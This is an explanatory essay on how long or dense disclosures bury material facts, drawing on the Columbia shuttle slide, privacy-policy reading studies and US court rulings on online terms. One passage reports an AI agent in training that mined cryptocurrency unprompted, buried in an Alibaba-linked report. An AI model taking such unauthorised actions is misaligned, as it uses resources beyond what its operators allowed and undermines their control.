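# Information Overload and Document Dumps: How Full Disclosure Can Conceal

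## How complete disclosure can hide a fact

A disclosure is information that a person or organization gives to people who have a right to it or a decision to make with it. Examples include annual reports, the terms of an online service and the files that one side of a lawsuit gives the other. Rules that require disclosure usually assume that people who receive a fact can act on it. That assumption fails when a document is so long, so dense or so full of other material that readers miss the fact they needed, even though it is in the document and nothing around it is false. Sometimes the writer intends this, but often nobody does.

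An engineering slide from 2003 shows that even a short text can hide a fact it discloses. While the space shuttle Columbia was in orbit that January, NASA managers had to judge whether a piece of insulating foam that broke off the fuel tank at launch had dangerously damaged the wing it hit. A team of engineers presented its analysis on slides from Boeing, a contractor. One slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", which sounds reassuring. Its last line gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 cubic inches for the test pieces. The engineers had based their damage estimate on debris 640 times smaller than the piece that hit the shuttle (a later analysis put the ratio at 400). The managers concluded that Columbia was in no danger and looked no further. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven people aboard.

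The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reprinted the slide in its report of August 2003, with comments by Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in presenting information. Tufte objected that the slide arranged eleven short sentences in six levels of hierarchy, and that its title referred to the choice of test model and not to the likely damage. The words "significant" and "significantly" appeared five times, with meanings that ranged from "detectable" to a 640-fold difference. The board thought it easy to see how a senior manager could read the slide, which included the number that undercut the analysis, and not realize that lives were at stake. The slide was only partly to blame, since managers had also refused the engineers' request for pictures of the shuttle, and worried e-mails never reached the people in charge.

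The size of the foam was a *material fact*, one that a reasonable reader would want to weigh in the decision that the disclosure serves. It was also a *buried fact*, a material fact that an author states but places, splits up or words so that a reasonable reader would miss it or its meaning. *Information overload* occurs when a reader has more to read than time or attention allows, and understanding or decisions get worse as a result. How soon that happens depends on the *reading budget*, the number of words a reader can read in the time available for a document. NASA's mission managers had a small reading budget. The first damage briefing took 40 minutes even after heavy cuts, and it was down to three minutes by the time it reached their meeting.

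Accountants include this problem in their definition of material information. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/2104* (2019), which adopted an international standard, defines information as material if "omitting, misstating or obscuring it" could reasonably influence the decisions of people who rely on a company's accounts. Information is obscured if it is communicated in a way that affects those people much as omitting or misstating it would. The EU replaced that regulation in 2023, but IFRS Community's *Materiality in IFRS Standards and Financial Reporting* traces the regulation's examples of obscuring into a newer standard, IFRS 18. The EU adopted IFRS 18 in February 2026 for financial years from 2027, according to XBRL International's *EU officially adopts IFRS 18* (2026).

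### Volume, mixing, difficulty and scattering

Text can conceal what it contains in four ways, which often occur together.

The simplest way complete disclosure can hide a fact is through volume. Even if every line is relevant, there may be more to read than readers have time for. NASA kept a list of 5,396 shuttle hazards. It classed 4,222 of them as failures that would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of those, which let the shuttle fly with the hazard uncorrected. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) called a system of that size exceedingly difficult to manage. More than a third of the waivers had gone ten years without a review.

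In mixing, the relevant fact sits among largely unrelated material. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a system for training AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with software tools. On page 15, in a chapter mostly about training data and methods, the team wrote that an agent in training had mined cryptocurrency without being told to. The abstract doesn't mention this. The report came out in December, but the passage drew broad attention only in March, after the head of another AI company quoted it online and called it "buried", according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026).

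Sentences that are hard to understand can hide a fact the document discloses. One line on the Columbia slide read "it is possible at sufficient mass and velocity", and a reader had to work out that "it" meant damage to the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat. Jargon, undefined abbreviations and stacked exceptions have the same effect. A patient reader can work out any one such sentence, but doing so leaves less time for the rest of the document.

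Full disclosure can hide a fact by scattering the pieces needed to understand it. Suppose page 4 of a loan agreement sets the interest at the bank's "reference rate" plus two points, and page 31 lets the bank set the reference rate as it likes. Together, these terms let the bank charge whatever interest it likes, but neither page is alarming alone. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same problem on a larger scale at NASA, where safety data were "tucked away in multiple databases" with no convenient way to combine them.

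The European Commission's examples of obscuring include using vague language, scattering information, hiding material information among immaterial information, and combining dissimilar items or separating similar ones. They don't include length alone. A company whose accounts are very long because it has many material things to report therefore appears to comply with the standard, but its readers may still miss most of what it discloses.

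### The arithmetic of a reading budget

A small model shows how quickly the odds fall. A document has *N* words, and a reader covers *r* words a minute for *T* minutes. The reading budget is *rT*, and the fraction of the document that the reader gets through is

*f* = *rT* / *N*

or 1 if the budget covers the whole. Suppose the reader dips into the text at random. The chance of reading any one fact is then *f*. If the author has split the fact into *m* pieces that lie far apart, the reader has to land on every piece, and the chance drops to roughly *f* multiplied by itself *m* times, or *f* to the power *m*.

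Take 10,000 words, 250 words a minute and 8 minutes. The budget is 2,000 words and *f* is 0.2. The reader finds a single fact 20% of the time and a two-part fact 4% of the time. With the same budget and other lengths, the chances are:

| Words in the document | Fact in one place | Fact in two pieces | Fact in three pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 40% | 16% | 6.4% |
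| 10,000 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 20,000 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

Doubling the length halves the chance of finding a fact in one place and quarters the chance of finding one split into two pieces. Difficult prose lowers *r*, and slowing a reader from 250 words a minute to 125 does the same harm as doubling the document's length. Irrelevant material increases *N*. Scattering a fact raises the exponent instead, so the reader needs more time for the same chance of finding it. In the 10,000-word document, a reader needs 20 minutes for an even chance of finding a fact in one place and about 28 minutes for an even chance of finding both halves of a split one.

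More readers help, though less than one might hope. If ten people each spend 8 minutes on the document and choose their passages independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them reads a given fact stated in one place, but only a 34% chance that at least one reads both halves of a split fact. If they compare notes afterwards and can combine halves read by different people, the chance of recovering the split fact rises to about 80%.

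The model's largest simplification is that readers dip into a document at random. Many start at the top and stop when time runs out, so they find a fact only if it is in the first 2,000 words. Headings and summaries also steer people toward the right page or away from it. The cryptocurrency passage in *Let It Flow* is under the heading "Safety-Aligned Data Composition", where someone interested in safety might well have looked but someone skimming for results would not. Search changes the odds even more, since a reader who knows the right word can find the fact in seconds in a document of any length. But that reader must first suspect that there is something to find. Skilled readers, such as auditors and litigators, know where bad news tends to be, so the model underestimates their chances of finding it.

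It may be too optimistic about ordinary readers, because it assumes that they read at all. Researchers have found that people spend little time on online terms. PC Pitstop, an anti-spyware firm, once offered $1,000 in its own software licence to the first person who wrote to a certain address. Nobody did so until four months and more than 3,000 downloads later, according to Techdirt's *Proof That (Almost) No One Reads End User License Agreements* (2005). One claim in 3,000 downloads is far below 20%. The offer was a stunt rather than a measurement, and some people may have seen it and thought it was a joke, but the result is hard to reconcile with many people having read the licence.

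The model also counts a fact as found once the reader has seen it. Anyone could read the Columbia slide in about a minute, which makes *f* equal to 1, but the officials still missed the point. A fuller model would multiply *f* by the chance that a reader who sees the fact recognizes its importance. Poor wording and irrelevant material around the fact both lower that chance.

### Attention as the scarce good

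The arithmetic reflects an argument that the economist Herbert Simon made in a 1971 essay, from which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints long passages. Simon argued that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" because information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. He compared information to his neighbors' pet rabbits, which make lettuce scarcer as they breed.

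Simon inferred that most of the burden of information falls on the recipient. An author who adds 1,000 words to a contract does the work once. At 250 words a minute, 10,000 customers who read the addition spend a total of 667 hours on it. Simon concluded that a new computer or office relieves an organization only if it takes in more information than it gives out, and that a good information system should reduce the time a manager spends receiving information. He was not very worried about the danger to individuals. He thought people had long had defenses against fast talkers, and he cited his father's rule never to sign anything in the presence of a salesman. In the model, the rule increases *T*, but it does little for someone who faces a new document every day.

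Simon's argument explains why readers run short of attention. In *Managing Opacity*, the communication scholars Stohl, Stohl and Leonardi (2016) ask how that shortage affects openness. They distinguish transparency, which lets outsiders follow how an organization reached a decision, from mere visibility. They call information visible if it is available, approved and accessible. Information is available if somebody recorded and stored it, and approved if law, custom or conscience has led its owner to release it. It is accessible if outsiders know it exists, can find it and have the skill to interpret it, all without excessive effort. Their example of poor access is the library of the London School of Economics in the early 1970s, where one of three catalogs listed books in the order they had arrived.

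Stohl and colleagues propose that, past some point, more visibility can leave outsiders knowing less, contrary to the usual assumption that it brings more transparency. They call this the transparency paradox and describe two ways it happens. In *inadvertent opacity*, an organization releases so much information that it unintentionally buries important items. In *strategic opacity*, someone who wants to hide a fact but must obey disclosure rules deliberately releases so much that the people who might have found it exhaust themselves sorting through trivial items. A subtler variant is to brief chosen audiences in advance with a favorable version, so that they believe they already know what the full announcement contains and do not study it.

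The account is theoretical. The bent curve in the article is an illustration that isn't based on measurements, and the article doesn't specify how much information is too much. The paradox also depends on how accessibility is defined. If accessibility includes the effort of getting at information, then a set of documents that takes months to sift is not very accessible, and the paradox looks more like a shortage of one of the three attributes. The idea still holds if one judges accessibility document by document, because each document is easy to open and read even though no one can get through them all.

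The distinction between strategic and inadvertent opacity is more useful than the curve, because the two kinds can look identical to a reader. The CAIB attributed the Columbia failures to habit, haste and a weak safety culture, which makes the slide a case of inadvertent opacity. *Let It Flow* is probably another, since its team asked other researchers to pay sustained attention to what it had found. PC Pitstop hid its offer deliberately, to prove a point. A reader could not tell these cases apart by the length or layout of the texts, and would need evidence about what the writers knew and wanted.

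### What sets it apart from lying, secrecy and omission

Lying means stating something one believes to be false, and omission means leaving a fact out. *The Dialogic Performativity of Secrecy and Transparency* (Fan and Christensen, 2024) uses "secrecy" to mean intentionally blocking information from particular parties, as distinct from what people merely happen not to know. A buried fact, by contrast, is true, present in the document and open to everyone who has it. If the reader has unlimited time, *T* in the model grows until *f* reaches 1, and a reader able to understand the text will learn the buried fact, whereas rereading can't recover a fact the author left out.

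These distinctions are less clear in practice. NASA's problem database included foam strikes only if officials had declared them "in-flight anomalies", so anyone searching it for a trend was hindered by omission, however large the database was. The title of the Columbia slide came close to a misstatement. One kind of concealment can also replace another. Fan and Christensen describe public bodies that must meet in the open, so their members settle delicate matters in informal "non-meetings". This is secrecy, whereas burying a matter in a 400-page agenda would have kept it in the open meeting.

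Flyverbom, Leonardi and colleagues (2016), in *The Management of Visibilities in the Digital Age*, treat disclosure, secrecy and transparency alike as "visibility management", and regard secrecy as neither good nor bad in itself. This approach is convenient for studying how organizations control what others see, but it does not settle who is to blame, and whether burying a fact amounts to deception is a separate dispute. In practice, a critic can expose a lie by pointing to the false sentence and an omission by pointing to the gap, but an author accused of burying a fact can point to the page where it appears.

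## How long privacy policies and terms of service take to read, and who reads them

That defense depends on the reader having had time to reach the page. This is especially doubtful online, where people who open an account agree to a privacy policy, which explains what a company does with personal data, and to terms of service, the contract for using its product. They are usually legally bound by that agreement even if they have read neither document. Researchers have measured how long these documents take to read and how many people read any part of them.

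### The 2008 estimate

The best-known estimate of reading time comes from McDonald and Cranor's 2008 paper *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*. US regulators had largely left online privacy to the industry, on the theory that people would read privacy policies and favor the sites that treated them well. To test what this theory required, McDonald and Cranor estimated how much time Americans would need to read the policy of every site they visited, once a year.

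"The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies" (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) examined the policies of 75 popular sites, which ran from 144 to 7,669 words, with a median of 2,514. At 250 words a minute, a typical speed for someone with a high school education, the median policy takes about 10 minutes to read.

The number of sites took more guesswork, because the audience-measurement firm Nielsen had weekly and monthly figures but no yearly ones. In March 2008 the average home user visited 40 different sites in a week and 119 in a month. Four weeks of 40 would make 160 if no site came up twice, so the monthly total was 74% of what it would have been without repeat visits. The same calculation for browsing at work gave 66%. McDonald and Cranor assumed that the months of a year overlap as much as the weeks of a month. They counted 112 sites a month at home and 59 at work, after dividing up the sites that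 people visit in both places:

- home: 112 × 12 × 0.74 ≈ 995 sites a year
- work: 59 × 12 × 0.66 ≈ 467 sites a year

Reading the privacy policies of 1,462 sites a year, at 10 minutes each, would take 244 hours, or 40 minutes a day. Lower and higher assumptions gave 181 and 304 hours a year.

McDonald and Cranor converted reading time into dollars by valuing time at home at a quarter of the average wage of $17.93 an hour, and time at work at twice the wage to include an employer's overhead. At those rates, a year's reading costs $3,534 per person and $781 billion for all 221 million Americans online. By comparison, online advertising in the United States was worth about $21 billion in 2007.

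The 10 minutes is the most solid number here. The yearly site count is too low if people have a few favorites and otherwise keep finding new sites, and too high if they rotate among a limited set. The monthly count has a clearer problem. The user in the model visits 171 sites, but Nielsen's average for home and work together was 105 per person. Nielsen's averages must cover different groups, since nobody can visit more sites at home than in total, and adding the home and work averages describes someone who browses heavily in both places. Using 105 sites and keeping the 74% gives a yearly count of 932 and about 156 hours of reading. However, McDonald and Cranor cite a study whose 25 participants averaged 390 sites in about 105 days, which fits the higher count better. They suspected that those participants, who were acquaintances of the researchers, browsed more than most people.

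The $781 billion estimate is weaker still. It values an hour at work at eight times an hour at home, so the third of the sites that people visit at work accounts for 79% of the total. Valuing every hour at the home rate lowers the total to about $240 billion. The calculation also counts 467 sites a year visited at work for each of the 221 million people, including those without jobs. Hardly anyone did the reading, so the country didn't lose the $781 billion it would have cost.

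McDonald and Cranor give 201 hours in their conclusion but 244 in their table, and later papers differ in the figure they quote. *Demo* (2025), a paper about a browser tool for questioning terms of service, quotes 201, and *Natural Language Processing of Privacy Policies* (2025) uses the lower bound of 181.

McDonald and Cranor also estimated that skimming policies for answers would take 154 hours a year. They tested 212 people online and excluded 44 as outliers. Each participant looked up answers to multiple-choice questions, such as whether the site used cookies, in one of six policies. The median times for the six policies ranged from 18 to 26 minutes, about twice as long as reading a typical policy straight through. But the yearly estimate uses only the time for the opening question, about the company's street address, which took 6.3 minutes. At 23 minutes a policy, skimming would take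 about 560 hours a year.

The test is more informative than the estimate. The longest policy had nearly seven times as many words as the shortest (6,329 against 928), yet the median times differed by at most eight minutes. People with a question in mind may spend most of their effort finding and understanding the right sentence. If so, shortening a policy would save them less time than the cut in word count suggests.

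### How policies have grown

Privacy policies are longer now than in 2008. For *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, Wagner (2022) collected 56,416 different policy texts from 1996 to 2021, using the Internet Archive for the older ones. The average policy had 1,146 words in 2000, 2,159 in March 2011 and 4,191 in March 2021.

The prose also became harder. Wagner used several formulas, among them Flesch Reading Ease:

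score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

On the Flesch reading ease scale, plain English scores above 60, and a text below 30 is best suited to university graduates. The average privacy policy's score fell from 37 in 2001 to 31 in 2021. Florida requires insurance policies to score at least 45, and only 6.7% of the privacy policies from 2021 scored higher than that. The formula doesn't measure meaning, so a vague promise in short words can still score well.

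Some of the growth followed laws meant to protect users. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Between March and June of that year, policies that mention it grew by 928 words on average, while the others grew by 159. After California's privacy act took effect in 2020, policies that mention it grew by 1,104 words, while the rest did not grow. Wagner suggests that companies had to add text to meet the new requirements and may have copied legal language to be safe. Some of the additions tell people about rights they did not have before. Ten minutes was once enough to read the median policy, but is now enough to read only about 60% of an average one.

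If a privacy policy is 4,191 words long, McDonald and Cranor's method gives a reading time of 17 minutes per policy and about 410 hours a year. Wagner made the same calculation and also got more than 400 hours. The calculation assumes that a person visits 1,462 sites a year, a figure from 2008, before most people had smartphones. With the lower figure of 932 sites, the total is about 260 hours.

Average length also depends on whose policies are measured. For March 2019, Wagner found an average of 3,599 words, while another research team, which included many little-known sites, found 2,178. *SoK* (2026), a review of work on privacy documents, reports averages from the research literature ranging from 1,522 to 3,057 words.

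More recent studies cover particular kinds of company. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, tracked AI companies' policies up to August 2025. Kang and McCosker (2026), in *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms*, examined the terms of 13 platforms. *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (2025) covers US banks, and *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026) covers 91 online shops with policies in Arabic, English or both.

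| Documents | Source | Words | Minutes at 250 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy policies, 75 popular sites | McDonald and Cranor | 2,514 (median) | 10 |
| Privacy policies, March 2021 | Wagner | 4,191 (mean) | 17 |
| Privacy policies, AI companies | Tao and colleagues | 3,346 (mean) | 13 |
| Terms of service, 13 social media platforms | Kang and McCosker | 5,010 (mean) | 20 |
| All privacy policies of a US bank | *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* | 769 (median) | 3 |
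| The same, largest banks only | *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* | 4,017 (median) | 16 |
| Privacy policies, 91 online shops | *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* | 1,943 (mean) | 8 |

The two rows for banks show that a typical figure can mislead. Most banks are small and publish little, but large banks have more customers, so the typical customer probably faces a much longer text than the typical bank publishes. Tao and colleagues call the AI companies' policies substantially longer than those of ordinary software. That is true compared with the 2019 average of 2,178 words, but the policies are shorter than Wagner's average for the same month.

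Word counts for a single policy also leave out the documents it links to. Tao and colleagues found 24 help articles about privacy alongside the policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but Anthropic and OpenAI also offer AI features for searching such material. Reading all 13 social media terms once, without any privacy policies, would take about four and a half hours at 238 words a minute, the speed Kang and McCosker use for adults reading silently.

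### Who opens the document

In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey that Kang and McCosker cite, 56% of American adults said they frequently click "agree" without reading a privacy policy, and another 22% said they sometimes do. Records of people's behavior show that they read even less than they report.

Some economists and legal scholars have argued that buyers can be protected even if most of them don't read the terms. Under the *informed-minority hypothesis*, which Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde applied to contract terms in 1979, a few careful buyers protect everyone else. A seller who cannot tell readers from non-readers has to offer both the same terms. If enough readers would refuse to buy on bad terms, the seller earns more by offering good ones. Scholars have often used this argument to oppose regulation of standard contracts.

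A simplified calculation shows how many readers that takes. Suppose a program sells for a price *p* and costs almost nothing to copy, and better terms cost the seller *k* a copy. A share *g* of buyers read the terms and refuse bad ones, while everyone else buys regardless. For each potential buyer, good terms earn *p* − *k* and bad terms earn (1 − *g*)*p* on average. Good terms therefore pay if

*g* > *k* / *p*

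If better terms cost 20% of the price, more than 20% of buyers have to be readers.

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the license agreement. Most who opened it read no more than a small part.

An earlier version of the study, by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), covers 66 companies and gives more detail. It includes only sellers that made the license available before purchase without forcing buyers to click through it. It counts as a reader anyone who had the license open for at least a second. Even among the 3,534 visitors to paid-software sites who reached the checkout, only 6 (0.17%) counted as readers. The median time on a license was 29 seconds, though the average license had 2,277 words and would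 take eight or ten minutes to read.

Bakos and colleagues estimated that better terms cost roughly 20% of the price, based on what software firms charged for a year of maintenance and support. At that cost, the necessary share of readers was about 200 times the share they observed. The 20% is a rough guess, but the hypothesis would still fail in this market if the guess were off by a factor of ten.

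The licenses may still be fair. A seller may offer decent terms to protect its reputation, and this can work even when very few people read them. Bakos and colleagues give the example of Facebook, which changed its terms in 2009 after a consumer site objected to a revision and the news media took up the story. But in 148,552 visits to software sites, the researchers found only three shoppers who had looked at information about license terms on a consumer review site.

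Some buyers might read the license only when they install the program, which would not show up in website records. MeasuringU's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* reports that about 2,500 people installing software from a large company spent a median of 6 seconds on the license screen.

Putting the document in front of people does not seem to help much. Bakos and colleagues concluded that the obstacle was reading and understanding a license, since opening one online takes little effort. In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, Marotta-Wurgler found that displaying a license more prominently had little effect on how many shoppers read it. Those who read it were equally likely to buy regardless of how one-sided it was. That second finding is a separate problem for the informed-minority hypothesis, which depends on readers rejecting bad terms.

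### Planted clauses

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) asked 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The students could accept its privacy policy by choosing "quick join", and 74% did so without opening it. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a policy that takes about half an hour to read. Everyone had to go through the terms of service, which take 15 to 17 minutes to read, and they spent an average of 51 seconds there. The median for each document was 14 seconds.

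NameDrop's terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Another clause let NameDrop share data with the US National Security Agency and with employers. The researchers report that 98% of the students missed these clauses and 93% accepted the terms. Information overload predicted less reading of the terms, which is consistent with length putting people off, but this correlation doesn't establish the cause.

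Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch repeated the test in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (2022) with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, a group that tends to express concern about online privacy. Instead of the child, the terms required users to give up a kidney within six months and at their own expense. The privacy policy was skipped by 77.6% of participants, and 83.4% accepted the terms. The median time spent on the terms was 32 seconds, enough to read about 130 of the 4,741 words. Elsewhere in the survey, participants said they had spent more than 16 minutes on the privacy policies of Facebook and Instagram when they joined.

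An absurd clause is a useful test because few people who read it and took it seriously would agree to it. But the experiment measures noticing only indirectly. In the later study, the researchers asked participants to describe any concerns about the documents. Four mentioned the organ clause, and the researchers inferred that the other 496 had probably not seen it. Yet 83 people refused the terms, and some of them may have seen the clause without mentioning it. Other participants may have taken it for a joke or assumed that no court would enforce it. All of them knew they were in a university study and had been told they could delete the account afterwards. PC Pitstop's hidden prize had one advantage over this design, because anyone who noticed it and believed it had a $1,000 incentive to report it.

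A clause requiring users to give up a kidney cannot show that people are wrong to skip real terms, because no genuine company asks for organs. Someone who expects the usual terms and could not change them anyway loses little by not reading. A more realistic clause in NameDrop's privacy policy let the company switch on a user's camera and microphone at any time without further notice. Only one of the 500 older adults mentioned it. This is better evidence that people can miss a material fact, although most of these adults had never opened the policy.

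The reading times, which do not depend on anyone's reaction to a clause, suggest that people might read a larger share of a shorter text. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe an experiment by Steinfeld in which people who saw a 451-word policy directly on the screen looked at it for nearly a minute, long enough to read about half of it. The older adults in the NameDrop study spent an average of 81 seconds on the terms of service, enough to read about 7%. The two groups and settings differed, but both results are consistent with people spending only enough time to read a few hundred words, however long the document is.

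## The duty to read and what counts as notice of online terms

American courts hold most people to online terms they haven't read. Under the *duty to read*, agreeing to terms binds a person even if they never read them. The rule doesn't literally require reading, but it makes the person who could have read a term and didn't bear the loss if the term turns out badly.

English and Scottish ticket cases of the nineteenth century set an early limit on this rule. In *Henderson v. Stevenson* (1875), a steamer passenger lost his luggage in a shipwreck, and a condition on the back of his ticket said the company was not liable. The House of Lords held that the condition did not bind him because nothing on the front referred to the back. In *Parker v. South Eastern Railway* (1877), a man left a bag in a station cloakroom and received a ticket with "See back" on the front and a £10 limit on the company's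 liability on the back. The company lost the bag, which was worth more than twice that. Lord Justice Mellish reasoned that the conditions would bind a customer who knew they were there, even if he never read them, but not one who did not know the ticket had writing on it. A customer who saw the writing but did not realize it contained conditions would be bound only if the company had given reasonable notice of them.

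There is a good case for the duty to read. Hardly anyone reads standard terms, so if nonreading were a defense, nearly every customer would have it. People could keep the contracts that went well and escape the ones that went badly, and courts would have to work out what each customer had looked at. A company with millions of customers also cannot negotiate with each one. The California Supreme Court's *Fuentes v. Empire Nissan, Inc.*, decided in February 2026, repeats an older description of take-it-or-leave-it contracts as "indispensable facts of modern life". Customers benefit too, because they can enforce a warranty they never read. But these arguments support enforcing standard contracts in general more than they support any one clause. A gym chain, for example, could sell millions of memberships without a clause that keeps its customers out of court.

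### Four kinds of online agreement

Most recent disputes over online terms begin when a customer sues and the company asks the court to send the case to arbitration, a private substitute for a trial, as its terms require. The terms often rule out class actions too. The company then has to prove that the customer agreed to the terms.

Courts sort online agreements by how the customer supposedly agreed:

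| Type | How the user supposedly agrees | What courts usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Browsewrap | By using the site, which has a link to the terms somewhere on it | Refuse to enforce it |
| Sign-in wrap | By clicking a button such as "Continue", near a notice that links to the terms | Decide by the design of the page |
| Clickwrap | By ticking a box or clicking a button to accept the terms | Enforce it |
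| Scrollwrap | By accepting after scrolling through the whole text | Enforce it |

Courts vary in the labels they use for online contracts, and Florida's use only two, browsewrap and clickwrap. The law professor Eric Goldman (2025), in *The Ninth Circuit Has a Lot to Say About Online Contract Formation*, calls the whole labeling scheme "trash" because judges pick a label and then apply ordinary contract principles anyway.

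California law has a two-part test for sign-in wraps. The website must give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and the user must do something that unambiguously shows agreement to them. When judges assess the notice, they consider the look of the page and the kind of transaction, reasoning that someone opening a long-term account is more likely to expect terms than someone making a single purchase.

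### ClassPass, screen by screen

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied this test closely in *Chabolla v. ClassPass, Inc.* (2025). Katherine Chabolla bought a trial subscription in January 2020 from ClassPass, which sells access to gyms and fitness classes. The company stopped charging her when the pandemic closed the gyms and started again about a year later. She sued over the new charges, and ClassPass asked for arbitration.

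Chabolla had gone through four pages to subscribe. The landing page offered a plan at $39 for the first month and $79 a month after that, with no mention of further terms.

Screen 1 asked for her email address, above a "Continue" button. Below that were a "Sign up with Facebook" button and then, in the smallest type on the page, a sentence explaining that clicking either button meant agreeing to the Terms of Use. The court accepted the sentence's wording but not its placement, because the majority thought that a customer using her email address would click "Continue" and read no further.

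Screen 2 had a field for her name. The notice was now above the button, where she had to pass it, but it began "By signing up you agree" and the page's only button was labeled "Continue". It was unclear which click would sign her up, and the majority found this too ambiguous to count as agreement.

Screen 3 took her card details. The sentence "I agree to the Terms of Use and Privacy Policy" appeared above a button labeled "Redeem now", with no explanation that clicking the button meant agreeing. A line about gift cards was just above it, so a customer might have thought "redeem" referred to gift cards.

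ClassPass argued that the screens together gave proper notice. Judge Mendoza wrote for the majority that "Three faulty notices do not equal a proper one". The majority would not combine the clear wording on screen 1 with the better placement of the notice on screen 2, because a click on one page could not show agreement to a notice on the next.

Judge Bybee, dissenting, would have accepted any one of the screens. Screen 1 had only 107 words, 18 of them in the notice, which was centimeters from the button. By screen 3, Chabolla had entered her email address, name and card number and only had to buy. The court had earlier approved similar pages from Ticketmaster and an online running store. Bybee warned that "minor differences between websites will yield opposite results" and that companies would retreat to clickwraps and scrollwraps. He argues persuasively that Chabolla knew she was buying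 a membership, but it is less clear that she knew she was also accepting a second document.

That document was fairly open about arbitration. Its second paragraph announced the clause in capital letters. The case turned on the link.

### Later rulings

Seven weeks later, the Ninth Circuit's *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025) made the second half of the test stricter. JustAnswer's customers paid between $1 and $5 to ask an expert a question, and the company then enrolled them in a subscription at $46 to $60 a month. The customers had seen different versions of its payment page. Two saw small notices away from the button, one of them in gray on gray, and the court found those too hard to notice. Three others saw a pre-ticked box beside a sentence beginning "I agree", and a button labeled "Connect now". The court held that a page must explicitly tell users which action will count as agreement,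 and that this version did not. It didn't decide whether the notice was visible enough. It added that the result might have been different if customers had ticked the box themselves.

Judge Ryan Nelson wrote the opinion, but in a separate concurrence he argued that the precedents behind it were mistaken. He wrote that in ordinary contract law, a person agrees by doing something others can reasonably take as agreement, and nobody has to state beforehand that the act will count as agreement. He preferred the approach of the federal appeals court in New York, which has accepted an "I agree" notice without a "by clicking" clause, even under California law.

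ClassPass won a similar case in April 2026, *Blackburn v. ClassPass USA LLC*, in the Northern District of California. The plaintiff was suing over credits that expired before she could use them. She had joined in 2019 on a page where the notice began "If you sign up through Facebook" but the button was labeled "Continue with Facebook". Screen 2 had failed in Chabolla's case because of a mismatch of that kind, but Judge Orrick thought the heading "Sign Up" made the meaning plain. When she rejoined in 2023, the notice referred to clicking "the button below", but there were two buttons. He read "the" as "either", since she could click only one.

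Goldman notes in *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation* that the order never cites the JustAnswer ruling. He also objects that the judge relied throughout on what reasonable users expect without citing any evidence about users. That criticism is fair, because a company could gather such evidence by showing the page to a few hundred people and asking what they had agreed to.

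Results elsewhere are just as mixed. Goldman (2025), in *The Ninth Circuit's Flood of TOS Formation Cases*, describes three Ninth Circuit rulings issued within two weeks. The court enforced the terms of a dating site that made users tick a box and those of a video service with a blue link just above its "Start subscription" button. It found no contract with a clothing company whose link was broken. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026), the Sixth Circuit called one mortgage site's notice a "close" question and enforced its terms. That court also applied California law, but it judged two screens together, as ClassPass had asked the Ninth Circuit to do. In May, the Eleventh Circuit applied Florida law in *Tejon v. Zeus Networks, LLC* (2026) and refused to enforce terms behind a small gray link beneath two large red buttons. One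 judge dissented, saying a reasonably prudent person would not have missed the link.

In *Schlueter-Beckner v. SimpliSafe, Inc* (late August 2026), the Ninth Circuit considered a home alarm seller's checkout page. The notice of terms was in gray type about half the size of the text on the "Place order" button. A warning that the site would save the customer's card details appeared just above it in larger navy italics. The judges took the contrast as further evidence that the notice was hard to see.

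### Seeing that terms exist and understanding them

Each of these decisions depended on a line or two of text on a web page, not on how long or difficult the terms behind the link were. The Eleventh Circuit came closest to considering the content of the terms when it noted that the Zeus page did not mention arbitration and that the company could easily have mentioned it beside the buttons.

The second half of the SimpliSafe ruling shows that notice does not require understanding. Both sides accepted that one plaintiff had agreed to the terms on a later form. Those terms adopted the rules of the American Arbitration Association, which let an arbitrator decide whether a dispute belongs in arbitration. The Ninth Circuit held that this was "clear and unmistakable" evidence of an agreement to leave that question to the arbitrator, although customers had to take several steps to reach the provision.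 The phrase is a legal standard for reading contracts, and the judges did not claim that the customer had understood any of this. The provision still bound the customer, even though a notice on the checkout page had failed because it was gray and small.

Preston (2015), in *Please Note*, reviewed a decade of earlier cases and found that courts enforced online terms with little if any discussion of their length, density or language. She argues that notice is the wrong thing to measure, because a consumer who notices a contract still won't read it and weigh its legal effects. The move to clickwraps that Judge Bybee predicted would give companies more certainty and make terms harder to miss. It probably wouldn't lead many more people to read them, since displaying software licenses more prominently hardly changed how many shoppers read them.

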